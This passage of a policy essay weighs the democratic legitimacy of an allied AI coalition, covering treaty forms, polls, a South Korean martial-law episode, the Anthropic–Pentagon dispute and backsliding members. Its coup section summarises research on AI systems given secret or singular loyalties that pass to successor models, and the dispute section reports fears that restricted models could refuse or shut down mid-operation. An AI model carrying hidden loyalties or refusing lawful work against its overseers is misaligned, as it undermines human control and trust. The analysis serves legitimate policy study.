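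The American political scientist Robert Dahl doubted that international organisations could ever be democratic. In *Can International Organizations Be Democratic?* (1999), he argued that citizens have little influence over foreign policy even at home, except when its harms become as great and visible as those of the Vietnam War. An international organisation is further from its citizens, serves a larger and more varied population, and lacks the parties and shared public debate that let voters form a view. Dahl thought governments might still have good reasons to create one, but should take the loss of democracy into account.

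Andrew Moravcsik argued in *Is There a "Democratic Deficit" in World Politics?* (2004) that critics hold international organisations to an ideal that no country meets. Democracies deliberately insulate courts and central banks from voters. He thought the European Union was legitimate enough because elected governments control it, most important decisions need wide agreement, and it has little power to tax or coerce.

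His reply applies to O'Keefe's regulatory club, because national parliaments would turn its standards into law, but not to a joint laboratory with a decisive lead, which would have more coercive power than any member's army.

### Treaty, executive agreement or contract

A coalition's legal form determines which legislatures can vote on it. MacAskill's plan for a joint project with nine founders is a useful test case.

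| Form | United States | The other eight founders |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of the senators present must approve | Parliaments in Germany, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands must approve; those in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand get time to examine it but need not vote |
| Executive agreement | The president can sign alone and tell Congress afterwards, or ask both houses for a simple majority | Depends on the content; minor or administrative agreements usually need no vote |
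| Contract with companies | No vote, except on the money | No vote, except on the money |

Even a treaty would not guarantee a parliamentary vote in four of the nine countries. Britain's House of Commons can repeatedly delay ratification, but only if it organises a vote against the treaty. In the Netherlands, parliament's silence can count as approval. Laws to carry out the treaty would need votes in all nine countries, and any parts of the treaty on trade might also need the European Parliament's consent.

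A treaty is harder to make than an executive agreement, but an American president may be able to withdraw from either without congressional approval. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 on six months' notice, without a Senate vote. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, and it could restrict withdrawal from an AI treaty in the same way.

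Contracts are the quickest form but involve the least public consent. A company's managers answer to its owners, and Amodei doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, can handle this much power. His own company's independent Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to hold it to its mission. Karpf thinks the industry should not shape its own regulation at all, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could already be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm.

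### What citizens say they want

Polls cannot replace a vote, but they show whether governments would have much public consent for an AI race. People in the polls below mostly favoured caution.

| Survey | Sample | What people chose |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, with the Special Competitive Studies Project, spring 2025 | 3,128 American adults | 80% would keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly; 9% preferred maximum speed with fewer rules |
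| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 American adults | 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or none ever; 5% supported fast, unregulated development |
| YouGov, for the campaign group ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | 87% backed a law making developers prove that systems are safe before release; 60% would outlaw "smarter-than-human" AI |

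The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI both campaign against superintelligence, and terms such as "superhuman AI" may alarm people who have never considered the subject. But the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Eric Schmidt founded, wants the United States to stay ahead of China, and its poll also found a large majority in favor of rules. The October 2026 poll mentioned earlier suggests that public opinion has not changed since.

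However, none of these questions asked whether people would slow down if China did not, which is the choice coalition supporters think governments face. About four in five Americans in the Gallup survey also thought it important for their country to have more advanced AI than others. About four in ten preferred to develop it with a broad group of allies and friendly countries, and about one in seven preferred to develop it alone. These answers suggest decent support for an alliance with safety rules and very little for scaling as fast as possible.

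Citizens of allied countries may also object to who leads. In early 2025, Pew Research Center asked 28,333 adults in 25 countries whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. Across those countries, a median of 55 per cent trusted their own government, 53 per cent the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. Only 44 per cent of Americans trusted the United States to do it.

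### Tools that could turn inwards

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI second among the actors he fears, after the Chinese Communist Party. Democracies have laws and habits that stop armies and spies from acting against their own population. AI could weaken these safeguards by replacing people who might refuse orders, which is also how it would strengthen autocrats. Amodei adds that some are already eroding in some democracies. He still wants to arm democracies with AI, and compares them to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it.

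He would forbid domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. Existing law may not be enough, because the American government could probably record every conversation on every street corner without breaking the constitution. Until recently nobody could have sorted through the recordings, but AI could use them to estimate the loyalty of most citizens. He asks for close oversight of autonomous weapons and AI strategists instead of a ban, because they have legitimate uses in defence. He worries most that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

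Recent events in South Korea, a likely coalition member, show how a leader's power can depend on soldiers' cooperation. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got in anyway and voted within hours to end martial law. A special forces commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag them out. If Yoon had sent a drone unit that took orders only from him, there would have been no commander to refuse that order.

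Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) analyse this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They identify three conditions that would let a small group seize power:

- Singular loyalty: AI systems in the armed forces or government obey one leader, even when the orders are illegal.
- Secret loyalties: someone trains a model to serve them while it appears to serve everyone. If that model helps to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.
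- Exclusive access: a few people control AI for strategy, hacking or weapons design that is much better than anyone else's.

A coalition with a decisive lead would by definition deny the best AI to everyone outside it. Inside the coalition, several governments with access to the same models could check one another, which is close to the paper's advice that many independent bodies should share the strongest capabilities. But protecting secrets requires limiting how many people have access. The paper also recommends that developers audit models for secret loyalties, and coalition partners would need to take part in those audits to trust them.

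The argument that AI could let a leader seize power without many helpers rests on reasoning about future systems, since nobody has yet attempted such a coup. The historical record is somewhat reassuring. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy fell in a country with a higher per capita income than Argentina had in 1975, and Yoon's attempt in South Korea also failed. But if coups in rich countries fail because too many people refuse to help, that record is weak evidence about a leader who does not need their help.

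### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a contract dispute centred on who should set these limits. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the undisputed facts. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

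In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs what the administration calls the Department of War, ordered that all its AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

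The Pentagon's argument was about accountability. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations and said such decisions belong to the president and the American people. The Pentagon denied wanting either forbidden use. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD.

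Officials also feared that Claude might fail them in combat. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic had offered exceptions that would require the Pentagon to call the company in real time. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) adds that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

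Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision, and that surveillance law predated AI that could analyse data on everyone. It accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. Amodei had told officials that the company did not object to the operation. The company also could not enforce its terms, because once the military had a model, Anthropic could not see what the military asked it, alter it or shut it down.

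Courts have disagreed over the government's treatment of Anthropic. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, and she struck down one of its two designations of the company. She noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but that threatening to compel a company's help is hard to reconcile with fearing that it will commit sabotage.

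On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's other blacklisting of Anthropic, which was made under a broader law. The majority thought it reasonable to worry that over-restricted models could shut down during operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic shapes every new version of Claude, and its good intentions made no difference under that law. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the next supplier would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to agree.

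The Pentagon is right that voters can remove a president but not Amodei. However, Congress had approved neither side's rule. One came from a company's terms and the other from a secretary's memorandum. The "any lawful use" rule protects citizens only as well as the law does, and the law may permit the street-corner recordings.

Congress could settle the matter itself. A provision by Senator Mark Kelly in the defence bill would keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026). A Senate committee had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026), but the bill is not yet law.

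Anthropic's surveillance limit covered Americans, so it did not protect Dutch or Japanese citizens, whose data an American-led coalition project might also handle. Hegseth also told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. A company's limits cannot restrain a government that can buy from someone else, and if the government ran a single project itself, no company would be in a position to refuse.

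### A member that dismantles its courts

Suppose voters in a member country elect a government that packs the constitutional court, ignores rulings against it and rewrites the election law. That government would have a veto over the coalition's decisions and a copy of the model weights on its own computers.

An elected government that undermines its courts can claim consent because it won the election, but it is destroying accountability, since voters need courts to enforce fair elections if they want to remove it. The coalition should therefore ask whether the government could still lose an election, regardless of the coalition's own view of the winner.

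The European Union's experience with Hungary suggests how hard it is for a coalition to act when a member becomes less democratic. After 2010 Viktor Orbán's government wrote a new constitution and forced many older judges to retire. EU governments can suspend a member's votes, but first all the others must agree that it has seriously and persistently breached the union's values. For years Hungary and Poland, which was in a similar dispute, could each block that agreement for the other. Withholding money had more effect. EU governments froze €6.3 billion of Hungary's funds in December 2022. A year later the European Commission released about €10 billion of other blocked money, and within days Orbán vetoed a €50 billion package for Ukraine, which he accepted in February 2024.

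A coalition of nine could avoid the EU's mistake by letting six of the other eight members suspend a government's vote. The government would then need three allies to block the suspension, instead of one. Members might abuse that rule to silence a government that kept voting against them, so suspension should first require an outside panel, such as the constitutional lawyers of the Council of Europe's Venice Commission, to find that the country's courts have lost their independence.

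The weights are harder to deal with, because nobody can make a government delete every copy. A copy would lose much of its value abroad within a year or so as rivals caught up, but it could remain useful at home for much longer, since police don't need the newest model to sort citizens' conversations. The coalition could stop sending chips and new versions but keep offering hosted medical and scientific services, so that citizens did not lose all the benefits of AI because of their government.

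Prevention would work better. Under MacAskill's scheme for dividing the encrypted weights, no government could use its copy alone. But smaller members want a working copy so that Washington cannot cut them off, and that copy would also stop the other members from cutting off an elected autocrat.

All these remedies depend on the coalition being able to do without the offending member. If the US government, the coalition's strongest member, were dismantling its country's courts, its partners could suspend its vote, but it would still have most of the chips, researchers and newest models. The partners could also withhold lithography machines and memory, but this would take months to have much effect. Until then, the main restraints on the US government would be American courts, Congress and elections, which it would be dismantling.
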